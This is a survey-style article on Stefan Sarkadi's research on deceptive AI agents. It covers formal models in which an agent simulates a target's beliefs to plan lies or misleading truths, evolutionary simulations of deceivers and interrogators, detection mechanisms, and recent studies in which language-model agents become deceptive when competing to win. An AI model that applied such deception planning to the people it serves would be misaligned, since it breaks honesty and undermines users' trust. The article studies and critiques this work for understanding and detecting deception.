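# Stefan Sarkadi on deceptive AI agents and machine theory of mind

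## Who is Stefan Sarkadi, and what does he count as a deceptive machine?

Stefan Sarkadi is a computer scientist who studies how artificial agents could deceive people and one another. In this literature, an agent is a person or program that holds information, pursues goals and acts on others, and a multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents. Sarkadi writes formal models of agents that plan deceptions, simulates societies that contain deceivers, and surveys the public about lying machines. Most of this work relies on "theory of mind", the ability to represent and reason about what someone else believes, wants and intends. He thinks a machine needs theory of mind to deceive, and that anyone trying to detect the deception needs it too.

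### Career and funding

Sarkadi came to computing from philosophy. On the outreach site I'm a Scientist, he recalls choosing philosophy at the West University of Timisoara, in Romania, because the queue to enrol in psychology was too long. He then took a master's in cognitive science at Edinburgh, where his 2015 dissertation was titled "Artificial Qualia: What is it like to be a robot?", according to the King's College London staff profile *Stefan Sarkadi*. He did his doctorate in computer science at King's, spending three months in 2018 at the MIT Media Lab, and finished his thesis, *Deception*, in 2021. A later King's staff page, *Dr Stefan Sarkadi*, describes the thesis as "the first full computational treatment of deceptive machines". The claim depends on the word "full", since Chiaki Sakama, Martin Caminada and others had formalised parts of the subject years earlier, and Sarkadi builds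 on their work.

After the doctorate he held a fellowship at Inria, the French computer science institute, in Sophia-Antipolis. He then returned to King's to work on a project within REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, according to REPHRAIN's *Stefan Sarkadi* (2023). He also became a lecturer at King's. He is now Associate Professor in AI for Defence and Security at the University of Lincoln, according to *Core Team*, the staff list of the Hybrid Intelligence and Deception Exploration (HIDE) Lab, which he leads. He seems to have moved in late 2024 or after, because the HIDE Lab home page still gave his King's title when it announced a workshop for the 2025 AAAI conference.

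His fellowship comes from a UK Intelligence Community scheme that the Royal Academy of Engineering runs with the Government Office for Science. The research is basic and unclassified, but members of the intelligence community choose the topics each year and applicants write proposals to fit, according to the Academy's *What is the UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowship scheme?*. In the Academy's *Scheme overview*, that community is broad enough to include the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Transport. Sarkadi's award, from the 2022 round and worth £200,000, pays for a project called "Enhancing deception analysis with storytelling AI". The software would turn the interactions of many agents into narratives, so that an analyst could work out which account of events best explains the evidence.

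Sarkadi had set this direction before receiving the money. In 2018, four years before the award, Sarkadi's two-page conference paper *Deception*, which shares its title with the thesis, already listed tools for intelligence analysts among its intended contributions.

### Deception, lying and bullshit

Philosophers have often defined deception by listing its forms, from causing someone to acquire a false belief to allowing them to keep one. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, sides with the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who objects that such a list catalogues behaviour without saying what deception is. Sarkadi's own definition goes by function. Deception is the intentional process by which one agent, the deceiver, makes another, the target, believe something the deceiver thinks false, with the aim of reaching a further goal. (Making the target disbelieve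 something the deceiver thinks true counts as well.)

The 2018 paper required only intention and false belief for deception. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) added the further goal to the definition as part of a formal model. Falsehood is always judged by the deceiver's own beliefs, so a deceiver who is wrong about the facts and talks someone into a belief that happens to be true has still deceived them. Read strictly, the wording also excludes part of the philosophers' list, since someone who notices your mistake and keeps quiet has not made you believe anything. Sarkadi says he does not want to restrict the subject to particular kinds of communication, so he may not intend that result.

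Lying is simpler, because it concerns only what a speaker says. In 2018, Sarkadi defined it as saying that something is true when it is false, or the reverse. This is broader than the everyday idea, since it includes honest mistakes. Bullshit, in the sense he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is making statements without regard for whether they are true. Neither act requires the speaker to know anything about the hearer's mind, but a deceiver has to anticipate what the hearer will conclude, and can mislead them with true statements. Suppose a neighbour with a reputation for lying wants you to stay at home. He knows the shop is open and tells you so, expecting you not to believe him. You assume it is closed and stay in.

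Deception does not need words. In the 2018 paper, Sarkadi imagines a person who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend so that the friend will rationally conclude that this person likes tea. He takes this to show that people can mislead an observer who has only data on their behaviour. He therefore models agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions instead of learning patterns from what they do. The example shows that the same behaviour can fit more than one intention, but it doesn't show how anyone would identify the true one, since the friend can infer it only from behaviour and context.

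A fully autonomous deceptive machine would be one that forms its own reasons and methods for deceiving, and that can work out how its messages change the minds of others. Sarkadi excludes chatbots that follow a deceptive script written by a person, as well as "stochastic parrots", a critical name for language models that produce sentences with no sense of what they mean in context. The organisers of a workshop he helped to run made a similar distinction in DeceptECAI's *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI @ECAI2020* (2020). They classed AI, for now, as a tool used by people who deceive, but expected the difference between deceptive tools and deceptive agents to fade. Their examples of emerging machine deception were deepfakes, troll-bots and the language model GPT-3.

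### Two ways to model a mind

Psychologists who study children have proposed two accounts of how theory of mind works, and Sarkadi uses both. In "theory-theory", a person holds a stock of beliefs about what others believe and want. In "simulation theory", a person imagines being in someone else's position and reasons from there. For example, you might know that a friend expects dinner at your house on Thursday, which is a stored belief about her belief. If you then imagine her hearing that you have a cold, and predict that she will assume the dinner is off, you have simulated her reasoning.

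Sarkadi combines the two, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman's hybrid account. The stored beliefs supply the premises, and the simulation derives what the other person would conclude from them after hearing something new. In the 2019 paper, he and his co-authors require a deceiver to have a model of the target's mind. They argue that if an agent happens to cause a false belief without having reasoned about the target, this isn't deception, because the result might as well have come from a random action.

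This definition is strict. Sarkadi's 2024 survey of the field includes robots that imitate the deceptive behaviour of squirrels, and he describes these robots as very limited in reasoning. Under his definition, it is hard to see how they deceive anyone, even if they mislead observers. The strictness lets him distinguish a machine that plans to mislead from one that merely has misleading effects, and any attempt to assign responsibility would need that distinction.

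Requiring a deceiver to have a model of its target also makes self-deception a puzzle, because a self-deceiver would need a model of itself. Sarkadi reasons that this model must be complete, so it would contain both the plan to deceive and the conflicting wish not to be deceived. He cites the logician Andrew Jones, who found special cases that are logically consistent, though Jones grants that the conflict remains latent in them.

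### What he takes from research on people

Three theories of human communication supply most of the working parts of Sarkadi's models.

David Buller and Judee Burgoon's Interpersonal Deception Theory (1996) treats deception as an exchange in which both sides face social and mental limits. The most important for Sarkadi are trust, cognitive load (how much information a person must juggle) and communicative skill. Deceivers under heavy cognitive load "leak" cues that contradict their message, but skilled communicators leak less because they handle the load better.

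Information Manipulation Theory 2, which Steven McCornack and colleagues published in 2014, concerns the information itself. The speaker selects part of what could be said and expects the hearer to reconstruct a whole from it. For example, a car dealer might know that you consider any car with one careful owner reliable. The dealer tells you that a car with five previous owners had only one, and you believe this and infer that the car is reliable. McCornack and colleagues call the speaker's half *pars pro toto* (the part for the whole) and the hearer's half *totum ex parte* (the whole from the part).

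Levine's Truth-Default Theory (2014) explains why the dealer so often succeeds. People believe what others tell them unless something in the situation prompts suspicion, so context matters most: who says what, to whom, when, and what the hearer already knows.

McCornack and colleagues argue that lying is no more mentally taxing than telling the truth, whereas in Interpersonal Deception Theory mental load is a main reason deceivers fail. Sarkadi handles this conflict by assigning the two theories to different levels, one to the processing of information and the other to the social factors that constrain it. This is workable for a modeller, but it does not settle which theory is right about people. Of the three theories, only Levine's mentions theory of mind explicitly. Sarkadi argues that the other two assume it, since a speaker can hardly choose the right part without some idea of the whole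 that the hearer will build from it.

Sarkadi favours these theories and distrusts lie detection based on surface cues, such as fleeting facial expressions, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen popularised from 1969 onwards. He reports a relatively strong consensus among researchers today that this approach detects deception only slightly better than chance, and he gives bias as a reason. One such bias is the "Othello error", named after the Shakespearean husband who takes his innocent wife's distress as proof of her guilt. Sarkadi uses the term as another name for confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already suspects. Ekman, who coined the term, used it more narrowly for the mistake of taking a truthful person's stress as a sign of lying.

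Sarkadi's survey of deceptive AI therefore leaves out machine-learning lie detectors that depend on such cues. He is more hopeful about interrogators who manage information, for example by pretending to already know a fact so that the suspect confirms it. He cites experiments by Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) in which training in such techniques improved detection.

### The workshops and the book

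Sarkadi searched AI publications from 2000 to 2022 and found 10,493 with "trust" in the title or abstract and 1,480 with "deception". He sought to give deception research a venue through two workshops that he co-organised and chaired. DeceptECAI was held with the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence on 30 August 2020, and DeceptAI with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence on 19 August 2021. Both took place online because of the pandemic. The programme for the first, which McBurney forwarded to colleagues in *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI* (2020), included a talk by the logician Hans van Ditmarsch on lies and computation and a panel on how to hold deceptive machines accountable. For the second, the organisers of the Deceptive AI workshop series invited Carlo Kopp, an early researcher on information warfare, and Serena Villata, who works on computational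 argumentation.

Springer published the papers in 2021 as *Deceptive AI*, a 179-page volume edited by Sarkadi, Benjamin Wright, Peta Masters and Peter McBurney. The editors accepted 12 of 16 submissions and grouped them under conceptual frameworks, agent-based approaches, logic-based approaches and machine learning. Masters and three colleagues open the book with a survey of how AI researchers characterise deception. Sakama contributes a logic that adds cause and effect to his earlier formal accounts of dishonesty, and Lyndon Benke and colleagues study how an agent can plan its movements to mislead an adversary. Because the editors accepted three-quarters of submissions, the volume is better evidence of who was working on the subject than of settled results.

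### DAMAS, a proposed tool for analysts

Sarkadi criticizes this literature for isolating single aspects of deception. He argues that logics of lying omit trust and bias, game-theoretic studies of strategy take the agents' knowledge as given, and laboratory robots barely reason. In the 2024 paper, he proposes combining these aspects in DAMAS, a framework for intelligence analysts.

These analysts try to infer the best explanation of evidence that an adversary may have planted. One of their standard methods is Richards Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they check each item of evidence against several possible explanations. Analysts find it tedious and mentally demanding. Under DAMAS, AI researchers would first write two kinds of model. Interaction models would follow what individual agents believe, say and infer during an exchange. Population models would leave out most of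 that detail and track what agents gain and lose by deceiving across a whole society. Sarkadi wants both to be modular, so that a researcher can add a new type of deceiver without rebuilding the rest. As a pattern to follow, he cites JaCaMo, a programming framework with separate layers for agents, their environment and their organisations.

The analyst would work with stories drawn from these models. Sarkadi borrows the method from Floris Bex, who studies reasoning about criminal evidence. A main story consists of smaller ones, and arguments link each of those to particular items of evidence. The analyst can then compare rival stories by how much of the evidence supports or contradicts them, and can ask what would have happened if one of the agents had acted differently. Storytelling programs would narrate the events and answer questions, adjusting the account to what the analyst already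 knows. If the analyst had grounds for an explanation that none of the models produced, the researchers would revise the models.

DAMAS remains a proposal. Sarkadi labels the paper "Work in Progress", describes in its conclusion what the framework would do "if developed", and reports no prototype or trial with analysts. No title in the HIDE Lab publication list, which runs to 2026, names a working version. Some components exist, including JaCaMo, the code for the 2019 model, and several simulations of deceptive societies. Elsewhere he raises questions without modelling them, such as which deceivers should lie and which should tell the truth when several share one target, and whether an extra deceiver helps or gets in the way.

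He also suggests that DAMAS could "ensure bias-free intelligence analysis", though no such tool could guarantee that. In the same paper he warns that modellers who start from a bias-prone theory will make errors in analysing deception. He relies on analysts to notice when the simulated agents' behaviour doesn't match the evidence and to send the model back for correction, but no one has yet tested whether they would.

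## How does a machine use a model of another mind to deceive, or to catch a deceiver?

The 2019 model by Sarkadi and colleagues is one worked example of the interaction models that DAMAS calls for. It follows a single exchange between two agents, from a question to the belief the answer produces. One agent, Ivan, asks the questions, and the other, Donald, may deceive him.

### Donald and Ivan

In the paper's real-world example, Donald sells cars. He believes a certain BMW is unsafe and not worth buying, but he wants Ivan to believe it is worth buying. Ivan doesn't know whether the car is safe. He believes that any safe car is worth buying, and Donald knows this about him.

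When Ivan asks whether the car is safe, Donald simulates both possible answers. He adds each one to his stored beliefs about Ivan and derives what Ivan would conclude. "It isn't safe" gives Ivan no reason to buy, while "it's safe" produces the conclusion Donald wants. For this step, Donald assumes that Ivan will believe whatever he hears.

Donald considers his uncertainty only afterwards, when he estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: Ivan's trust in him, his own communicative skill (here, his ability to read that trust) and his confidence in his model of Ivan. A reckless Donald lies if the result is at least 0.25, and a cautious Donald only if it is at least 0.75. Otherwise he tells the truth. Ivan's decision depends only on his trust in Donald. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical Ivan if it is at least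 0.75. Below his threshold, Ivan believes the opposite of what Donald said.

When all three numbers are 0.8, the estimate is 0.51, so a reckless Donald lies. Even a sceptical Ivan believes him, because trust of 0.8 is above the higher threshold. In the paper's main worked example, trust is 0.4 and the other two numbers stay at 0.8, so the estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26.

| Donald | Ivan | Donald's answer | Ivan's reaction | Does Ivan end up with the false belief? |
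|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | Truth | Disbelieves it | Yes |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Lie | Disbelieves it | No |
| Cautious | Credulous | Truth | Believes it | No |
| Reckless | Credulous | Lie | Believes it | Yes |

Against a sceptical Ivan, the honest Donald gets what he wants and the liar doesn't.

Sarkadi and colleagues also implemented the model in Jason, a language for building agents. Agents in an earlier program by some of the same researchers could lie, bullshit and deceive, but they were certain of everything and did not simulate their targets. In the 2019 version, an agent can distinguish not knowing whether Ivan has a view on something from knowing that he has none. Donald must know that Ivan has no view before he tries to deceive him.

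### Unintended deception

Sarkadi and colleagues call the case in the first row of the table "unintended deception" and treat it as their most significant result. Donald has given up on deceiving Ivan and admits that the car is unsafe. Ivan takes this for a lie, decides the car is safe and concludes that he should buy it. They infer that sceptics can deceive themselves without any effort from a deceiver, and that scepticism can therefore harm the sceptic.

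The name fits badly with the paper's definition of deception, which requires intention. Donald wants Ivan to hold the false belief, but he did not choose his answer to cause it. The case counts as a *successful* deception only because the paper defines that term separately, by its outcome. It seems more natural to say that Ivan made a mistake that happened to suit Donald.

Ivan's mistake comes from the rule that a distrustful listener believes the opposite of what he hears. Scepticism only widens the range of trust in which this happens, since in the paper's full set of outcomes a credulous Ivan makes the same mistake once his trust drops below 0.25. Someone who distrusts a car dealer can usually suspend judgement or ask a mechanic, but this Ivan has to believe one thing or the other. He also relies on stored beliefs and, unlike Donald, doesn't simulate the other's reasoning, so he never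 considers why a dealer would criticise his own car.

The calculation of success is also crude. The authors set trust, skill and confidence by hand and say that computing them is outside the paper's scope. Multiplying the numbers treats them as independent. It also makes a Donald who is bad at reading trust always underestimate it, when one would expect him to err in both directions. A cautious Donald whose skill and confidence are both 0.8 will never lie, even to an Ivan who trusts him completely, because his estimate of success cannot exceed 0.64.

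Donald also does not consider how a *distrustful* Ivan would take his answer. The neighbour who truthfully says that the shop is open does consider how a distrustful listener would take it. Sarkadi and colleagues note that an agent would need more deeply nested theory of mind to exploit a sceptic on purpose. They leave that to future work, along with an Ivan who can simulate Donald.

### The arms race

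The level of theory of mind is the number of times this reasoning is nested. At the first level, Donald considers what Ivan believes. At the second, he considers what Ivan thinks Donald believes, which he would need to do to trick Ivan by telling the truth.

In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), Sarkadi studied populations whose members can reason at different levels. His Evolutionary Deception Game contains agents that deceive and agents that investigate deception. Agents earn payoffs from their encounters, and strategies that earn more become more common. Sarkadi found a cycle in which investigators dominate deceivers when they reason one level higher, deceivers then have a reason to move up a level, and investigators have to follow. Higher levels affect the two roles differently. Population size and social learning, in which agents pick up strategies from one another, also influence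 which strategies dominate.

Theory of mind therefore helps both deceivers and the agents trying to catch them. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026), a later study of agent societies, likewise concludes from this work that agents that can out-reason deceivers also put pressure on deceivers to reason better.

The race to model other minds more deeply need not go on forever. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) used evolutionary game theory to explain why people have only limited theory of mind. They found that an informational cost keeps highly sophisticated reasoners from fully exploiting simpler ones, and that cooperation favours lower levels of theory of mind. Their explanation does not require assuming that bigger brains use more energy.

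Deep reasoning can also backfire. *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (2023), by Nitay Alon and colleagues, reports simulations in which deeply nested reasoning produced successful deception and reasonable scepticism when its depth suited the opponent. Agents that reasoned too deeply for their situation became paranoid and lost trust and reward. An investigator who always adds another level of reasoning may therefore start to see plots in honest behaviour, which is also the sceptical Ivan's problem.

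### Can a shallower reasoner defend itself?

If investigators must always reason one level higher, anyone who can't is vulnerable to those who can. Alon, Barnby and colleagues, including Sarkadi, propose a partial solution in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026). The symbol is the Hebrew letter aleph, and IPOMDP stands for "interactive partially observable Markov decision process", an existing framework for agents that must act while unsure what other agents believe and want.

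An agent in this framework keeps a list of the types of opponent it might be facing, with a probability for each. After each of the opponent's moves, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the types that were likely to make that move and lower the rest. But the list contains only types that reason less deeply than the agent, so the agent wrongly attributes a deeper opponent's moves to one of these shallower types. Alon and colleagues argue that no agent can simply add the deeper type, because a model of that type would have to include a model of the agent itself.

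They build this gap into their definition of deception. The deceiver must reason at a higher level than the victim and gain from the deception. The victim must find a false type at least as probable as the true one, and choose worse than it would have with a full understanding. This definition is narrower than Sarkadi's 2019 one because it excludes false beliefs that have no effect and bluffs between agents who reason at the same level.

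Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of two broad types of sender. A random sender makes arbitrary offers, while a threshold sender starts close to zero and raises its offers after refusals, up to a limit. The receiver therefore gains by refusing low offers from a threshold sender, but not from a random one, whose offers don't depend on refusals.

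A sender who reasons one level above the receiver can exploit this. It first makes a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver infers that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one.

The ℵ mechanism adds two checks, which the receiver runs in each round against every type on its list:

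- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, a common file-compression program. It then compresses the real sequence. Repetitive offers compress more than random ones, so a supposedly random sender who keeps making the same low offer gives itself away.
- **Expected reward.** The receiver compares its total earnings so far with what it would have earned from that type.

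The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no types remain, it infers that it is facing something outside its model, but it can't tell what. It then stops trying to predict the sender and refuses every further offer. This costs both of them money, but the deeper sender can simulate the receiver and predict the refusals, so the threat can deter it.

In the illustrated runs, the mechanism cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and pay more to do so. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it.

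The receiver did not always earn more when the gap was smaller. Without the mechanism, a deceived receiver earned about 0.1 per round. Against a deceiver with a low threshold, most settings of the two checks raised this amount and the best doubled it, but some cut it by more than half. A deceiver with a high threshold usually triggered the refusals early, and both sides lost.

The mechanism also works in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two payoff tables is in force, and only the "row" player may know which. A row player who reasons one level above its opponent bluffs by opening with a move that suits the other table. An opponent that reasons one level above the row player sees through the bluff and exploits it. With the ℵ mechanism, the row player notices that this opponent's moves are not typical of any type it knows, and switches to the move whose worst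 outcome is least bad. In this game that means playing honestly, and both players end up with zero.

The main weakness of the receiver's mechanism is false alarms. Against a sender who was in fact random, it raised a false alarm in somewhat under half of games at the loosest settings and in nearly all games at the strictest. Even the loosest settings lowered the receiver's average reward from about 0.5 to 0.4 per round. No single setting was best against every sender, and the receiver has to choose one without knowing whom it will meet. The expected-reward check, as tested, also flags unusually generous strangers. A deceiver who imitates a known type perfectly would escape both checks.

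Alon and colleagues suggest that similar checks could flag language-model output that doesn't fit its context, but they tested only simulated players in these two games. Their result still qualifies the idea of an arms race, because a shallower agent can sometimes make deception less profitable even though it can't work out what a deeper deceiver is doing.

### Training a language model to spot deceivers

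In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a detector to reason about what suspects want it to believe. They work independently of Sarkadi, but they cite the arms race he describes as a reason why an investigator must model how the deceiver models the investigator. They add that people mostly reason at the first or second level, so a detector does not have to reason much beyond those levels.

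The setting is a version of the party game Avalon in which three Good players and two Evil players send small teams on quests, and an Evil team member can secretly make a quest fail. The Evil players know who everyone is. One Good player, the Investigator, has to identify the Evil players from the votes, the quest results and the discussion.

AVCORP is a collection of 5,000 remarks from 250 such games. Language models wrote the dialogue using 37 tactics, which the researchers drew from philosophical work on lying and the same communication theories Sarkadi uses. In each round, the Investigator records the case for each player being Good and the case for their being Evil, how strongly it suspects them, and what they believe. For strong suspects, it also records what they want others to believe, and why. Using this reasoning, the Investigator identified both Evil players by the end of 93% of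 games, compared with about 17% for a random guess.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The best version identified exactly the right pair in 18 games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14. The result is strong for a small model, but it comes from a single training run and 25 games.

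Results on 20 games between people were mixed. Round by round, every trained version beat the untrained model on a score that penalises both missed deceivers and false accusations. But the version that did best on the synthetic games named the right pair at the end of only 7 of the 20 human games. The untrained model did so in 4 games with the same prompt and 8 with a different one.

The training data also contains a shortcut. Each training prompt included the reference reasoning from earlier rounds, and repeating the previous round's reference verdict would be enough to solve 18 of the 25 test games. The detector couldn't copy those verdicts during the test, when it saw only its own earlier reasoning. But it may still have learned to rely on previous verdicts, in which case an early mistake would persist through the game.

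AVCORP is encouraging but indirect evidence for Sarkadi's thesis that detection needs theory of mind. Every trained version learned from the nested beliefs, so the scores don't show how much those beliefs contributed. The deceivers are also artificial, because the researchers fixed each quest's result before any dialogue existed.

### How would anyone know that a machine has theory of mind?

Psychologists often test children with the Sally-Anne task. In one version, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who says Sally will look on the table understands that Sally holds a false belief.

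*All You Need is Sally-Anne* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), which Sarkadi co-wrote, presents an AI model that surpasses theory-of-mind tests designed for three-year-olds and calls this "strong support for the presence of ToM in AI systems". The abstract seems ironic, since its conclusion goes so far beyond the evidence. The paper also appeared on 31 March, the day before April Fools' Day, and its title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models. Taken literally, the claim would be odd coming from Sarkadi, because a deceiver in his own models needs to do much more than pass such a test.

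*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argues that passing a theory-of-mind task does not show that a language model has theory of mind, because the model may match people's answers without performing the same computation. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored perfectly on stories built exactly like Sally-Anne, but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. Students averaged 96% on a set of the generated stories. Both models are now old, so their scores are little evidence about current systems, but a familiar puzzle is still a weak test for any model whose training data may have included it.

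The Sally-Anne task also leaves out most of what a deceiver does. The test-taker makes a prediction about Sally but has no stake in what she believes. Donald, as the deceiver, has to work out how each thing he might say would change Ivan's beliefs, then choose what to say based on his own goals. A model could pass the Sally-Anne task without being able to do this.

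## What does deception do to a society of agents, and which kind of policing works?

Donald's lie affects one buyer. Sarkadi also uses population models to study whether lying spreads through a society, which depends on how well liars do compared with everyone else. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) ask whether a society that shares knowledge can survive members who only pretend to contribute, and what kind of policing would keep them in check.

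### Knowledge as a common good

They start from the public goods game, a standard model of cooperation. Suppose five people can each put one unit into a pot. The game triples the pot and splits it equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each gets three units back, a profit of two. If one person holds back, everyone receives 2.4 units, which is all profit for the person who contributed nothing. Each person therefore does better by not contributing, and if they all reason this way, the pot stays empty.

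In the 2021 paper, the pot is a society's shared knowledge. Cooperators contribute truthful information, while defectors openly take without contributing. Deceivers don't contribute either, but they pass for cooperators, so the agents who punish defectors leave them alone. Loners stay out of the game and collect a small fixed payoff.

Several kinds of agent do the policing, partly funded by a small tax on cooperators:

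- **Peer punishers** pay for each defector they punish.
- **Pool punishers** pay a fixed fee in advance to punish defectors. Sarkadi and his co-authors treat this as centralised policing.
- **Interrogators** pay to question others and fine the deceivers they find, but ignore defectors.
- **Hybrids** do both jobs. A peer hybrid punishes defectors one by one, and a pool hybrid pays the fixed fee.

Each simulated society has 100 agents, all defectors at the start, and runs for 100,000 rounds. Agents tend to copy strategies that have higher payoffs than their own, and occasionally try one at random. The researchers ran six mixes of strategies 1,000 times each, under two strengths of copying.

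### What deception costs the deceiver

Deceivers avoid the contribution but have to keep up the pretence. Their cost has two parts, both taken from Interpersonal Deception Theory: the cognitive load of fooling people and the leakage of evidence to interrogators. With the paper's standard fine of 0.8 for a deceiver, the formula comes to:

cost = (1 − skill) × [agents to deceive × (1 − trust) + 0.8 × interrogators]

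Trust is the share of the society that is not openly defecting. That share is then multiplied by 4/99, the chance that any particular agent is in the same group of five.

In an example society, there are 20 defectors and 80 agents to deceive, including 10 interrogators, and trust is 0.8. A deceiver with a skill of 0.5 has a cost of (1 − 0.5) × (80 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 10) = 12, or about 0.48 after scaling. With a skill of 0.9, the scaled cost falls to about 0.10. An honest agent contributes one unit, so the first deceiver saves about half a unit and the second about nine-tenths.

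If nobody defects and nobody interrogates, trust is 1 and an agent loses nothing by deceiving. The most cooperative society is therefore the easiest to exploit. An earlier model by Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson gave a similar result, and The Conversation's *The evolution of lying* reports their finding that more cooperative primate species deceive more often.

Only open defection lowers trust in the formula, so a society made up entirely of deceivers would still be fully trusting. Truth-default theory, however, predicts that people start to doubt one another as evidence of deception builds up. The 2021 paper describes this effect but doesn't include it in the formula.

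### Which police restore cooperation?

The table gives the long-run averages. The remaining agents in each case are loners.

| Strategies available besides cooperators, defectors and loners | Strong copying: cooperate | Strong copying: free-ride | Weaker copying: cooperate | Weaker copying: free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer and pool punishers, no deceivers | 99% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Peer and pool punishers, deceivers | 20% | 62% | 19% | 62% |
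| Interrogators, pool punishers, deceivers | 19% | 59% | 19% | 59% |
| Interrogators, peer punishers, deceivers | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Pool hybrids, deceivers | 13% | 60% | 14% | 60% |
| Peer hybrids, deceivers | 77% | 16% | 28% | 49% |

Without deceivers, peer punishers take over almost completely. When agents can also deceive, open defection comes back, and defectors (32%) outnumber deceivers (29%). Deceivers do better than the peer punishers who were keeping defectors down, so both kinds of free-rider benefit.

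Adding interrogators as a separate force barely helps. Alongside pool punishers, they reduce deceivers to 21%, but defectors rise to 38%. Only the peer hybrids restore cooperation, and only when agents always copy the better strategy.

Even then, most of the cooperators are police, with peer hybrids making up 74% of the society and ordinary cooperators 3%. Hybrids pay to question cooperators and deceivers but not one another, and a peer hybrid pays to punish only when there is an offender, so policing costs almost nothing once nearly everyone is a peer hybrid. A pool hybrid pays its fee of 0.7 in every game it plays, even if there are no offenders. The share of peer hybrids also varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

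The copying strength labelled "weak/intermediate" is 1,000, and the strong one is infinite. If agents follow the logistic copying rule common in such models, even a strength of 1,000 makes them switch almost every time another strategy's payoff is just 0.01 higher. The headline result would then require agents to respond to still smaller differences in payoff, which people rarely notice.

Sarkadi and his co-authors also varied the taxes and fines. A higher tax helps peer hybrids, but where no one investigates deception, it helps the deceivers, who don't pay it. Raising the fine reduces deception wherever there are interrogators, but for pool hybrids cooperation begins to recover only when the fine exceeds 800, a thousand times the standard amount.

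As a deceiver's skill approaches 1, deception takes over under every form of policing tested, even peer hybrids. The formula almost guarantees this, because it multiplies every loss from deceiving by (1 − skill), so a perfect deceiver loses nothing and never gets caught. A deceiver may not need to be close to perfect, though. A lone deceiver among 99 peer hybrids avoids a contribution of 1 and loses 3.2 × (1 − skill), so by the paper's formulas it gains more than it loses once its skill exceeds about 0.7.

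### Avoiding a "Tragedy of the Digital Commons"

The philosophers Gian Maria Greco and Luciano Floridi coined the phrase "Tragedy of the Digital Commons" in 2004, adapting Garrett Hardin's idea that people ruin a shared resource when each takes what suits them. In the digital version, people exploit and pollute shared information. Sarkadi and colleagues warn that machines able to deceive and learn from social interaction could make this worse, because they would adopt deception whenever it benefited them.

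They advise against regulating public knowledge centrally. They prefer systems in which members check one another's claims, can see what others have said before, know where information comes from, and can demote unreliable sources. One example is Silk Road, an illegal online drug market whose users checked sellers' records on a public forum and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. Another is WT.Social, a social network founded by Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, which encouraged members to remove bad material themselves. They also suggest that AI agents able to reason about deception could work as editors and investigative journalists, matching the skill of deceptive machines.

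This advice goes further than the simulations support. Peer hybrids and pool hybrids investigate deception in the same way, individually and after the game, so the simulations never compare central with peer fact-checking. The two differ only in how they pay to punish *open* defectors. The advantage of "decentralised" policing therefore comes from paying per offender instead of a fixed fee, and a central regulator that charged by the case might do just as well. Silk Road is also an awkward example of decentralisation, since an administrator ran the site and held buyers' money in escrow.

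The model also leaves out the harm that false information can do. It counts a deceiver's false information as a missing contribution, so lying does no more harm to the pot than silence. In real life, a convincing false report about a medicine can be much worse than no report. The model also doesn't distinguish between humans and machines, only between agents' strategies, so the warning about AI comes from the discussion and not from the results. The researchers took many of the parameters from earlier work on punishment and corruption, and left it to future work to fit the model to data on human lying. They call the study a "proof of principle", which seems fair.

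More recent evidence supports the advice on reputation but complicates the case against deception. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which language-model agents announce whom they will attack next and may then do something else. Letting the agents remember one another's reputations raised the survival rate from 26% to 32% without deception and from 40% to 47% with it. But allowing deception also raised survival, by about 15 percentage points, even though attacks increased. This may be partly because the game counts a bluff as deception, and an agent that threatens an attack but doesn't carry it out spares its target.

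### Wanting to win and trusting less

In the public goods game, agents copy whatever earns more. In *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) consider agents with different motives. They find that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, and not when they care only about their own payoffs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rival strategy can displace it once it is common.

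Suppose a deception leaves you one unit worse off and your target three. You won't bother if you only want to do well, but you will if you want to beat the target, because you gain two units on them. Fines don't easily deter an agent that wants to beat its target, because the fine has to hurt the agent more than the deception hurts the victim.

Recent work with language models fits the part of this finding about competition. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their own strategies in a bidding contest became more deceptive over time when winning was their only goal. Researchers could steer agents towards honest strategies that won, but deceptive strategies transferred better to new settings. Because the agents in this condition were all trying to win, the result is little evidence of how they would behave if their goal were only a good outcome for themselves.

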